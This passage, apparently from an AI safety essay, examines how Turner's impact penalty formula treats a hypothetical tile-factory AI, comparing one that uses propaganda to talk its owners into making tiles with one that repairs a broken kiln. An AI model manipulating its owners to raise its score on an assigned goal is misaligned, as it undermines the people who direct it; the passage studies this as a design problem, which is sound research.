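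Of these examples, the propaganda is closest to the AI that talks the owners into making tiles. Turner's final formula counts it as a gain in capacity because it raises the AI's future score on the assigned goal above what doing nothing would give. But the formula gives repairs the same penalty. Suppose the owners already want tiles, but a kiln breaks and production will stop unless the AI fixes it. Fixing it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, as persuading reluctant owners did. Comparing the factory with its condition before the breakdown would avoid penalizing the repair, but it would introduce the other faults of a fixed baseline.
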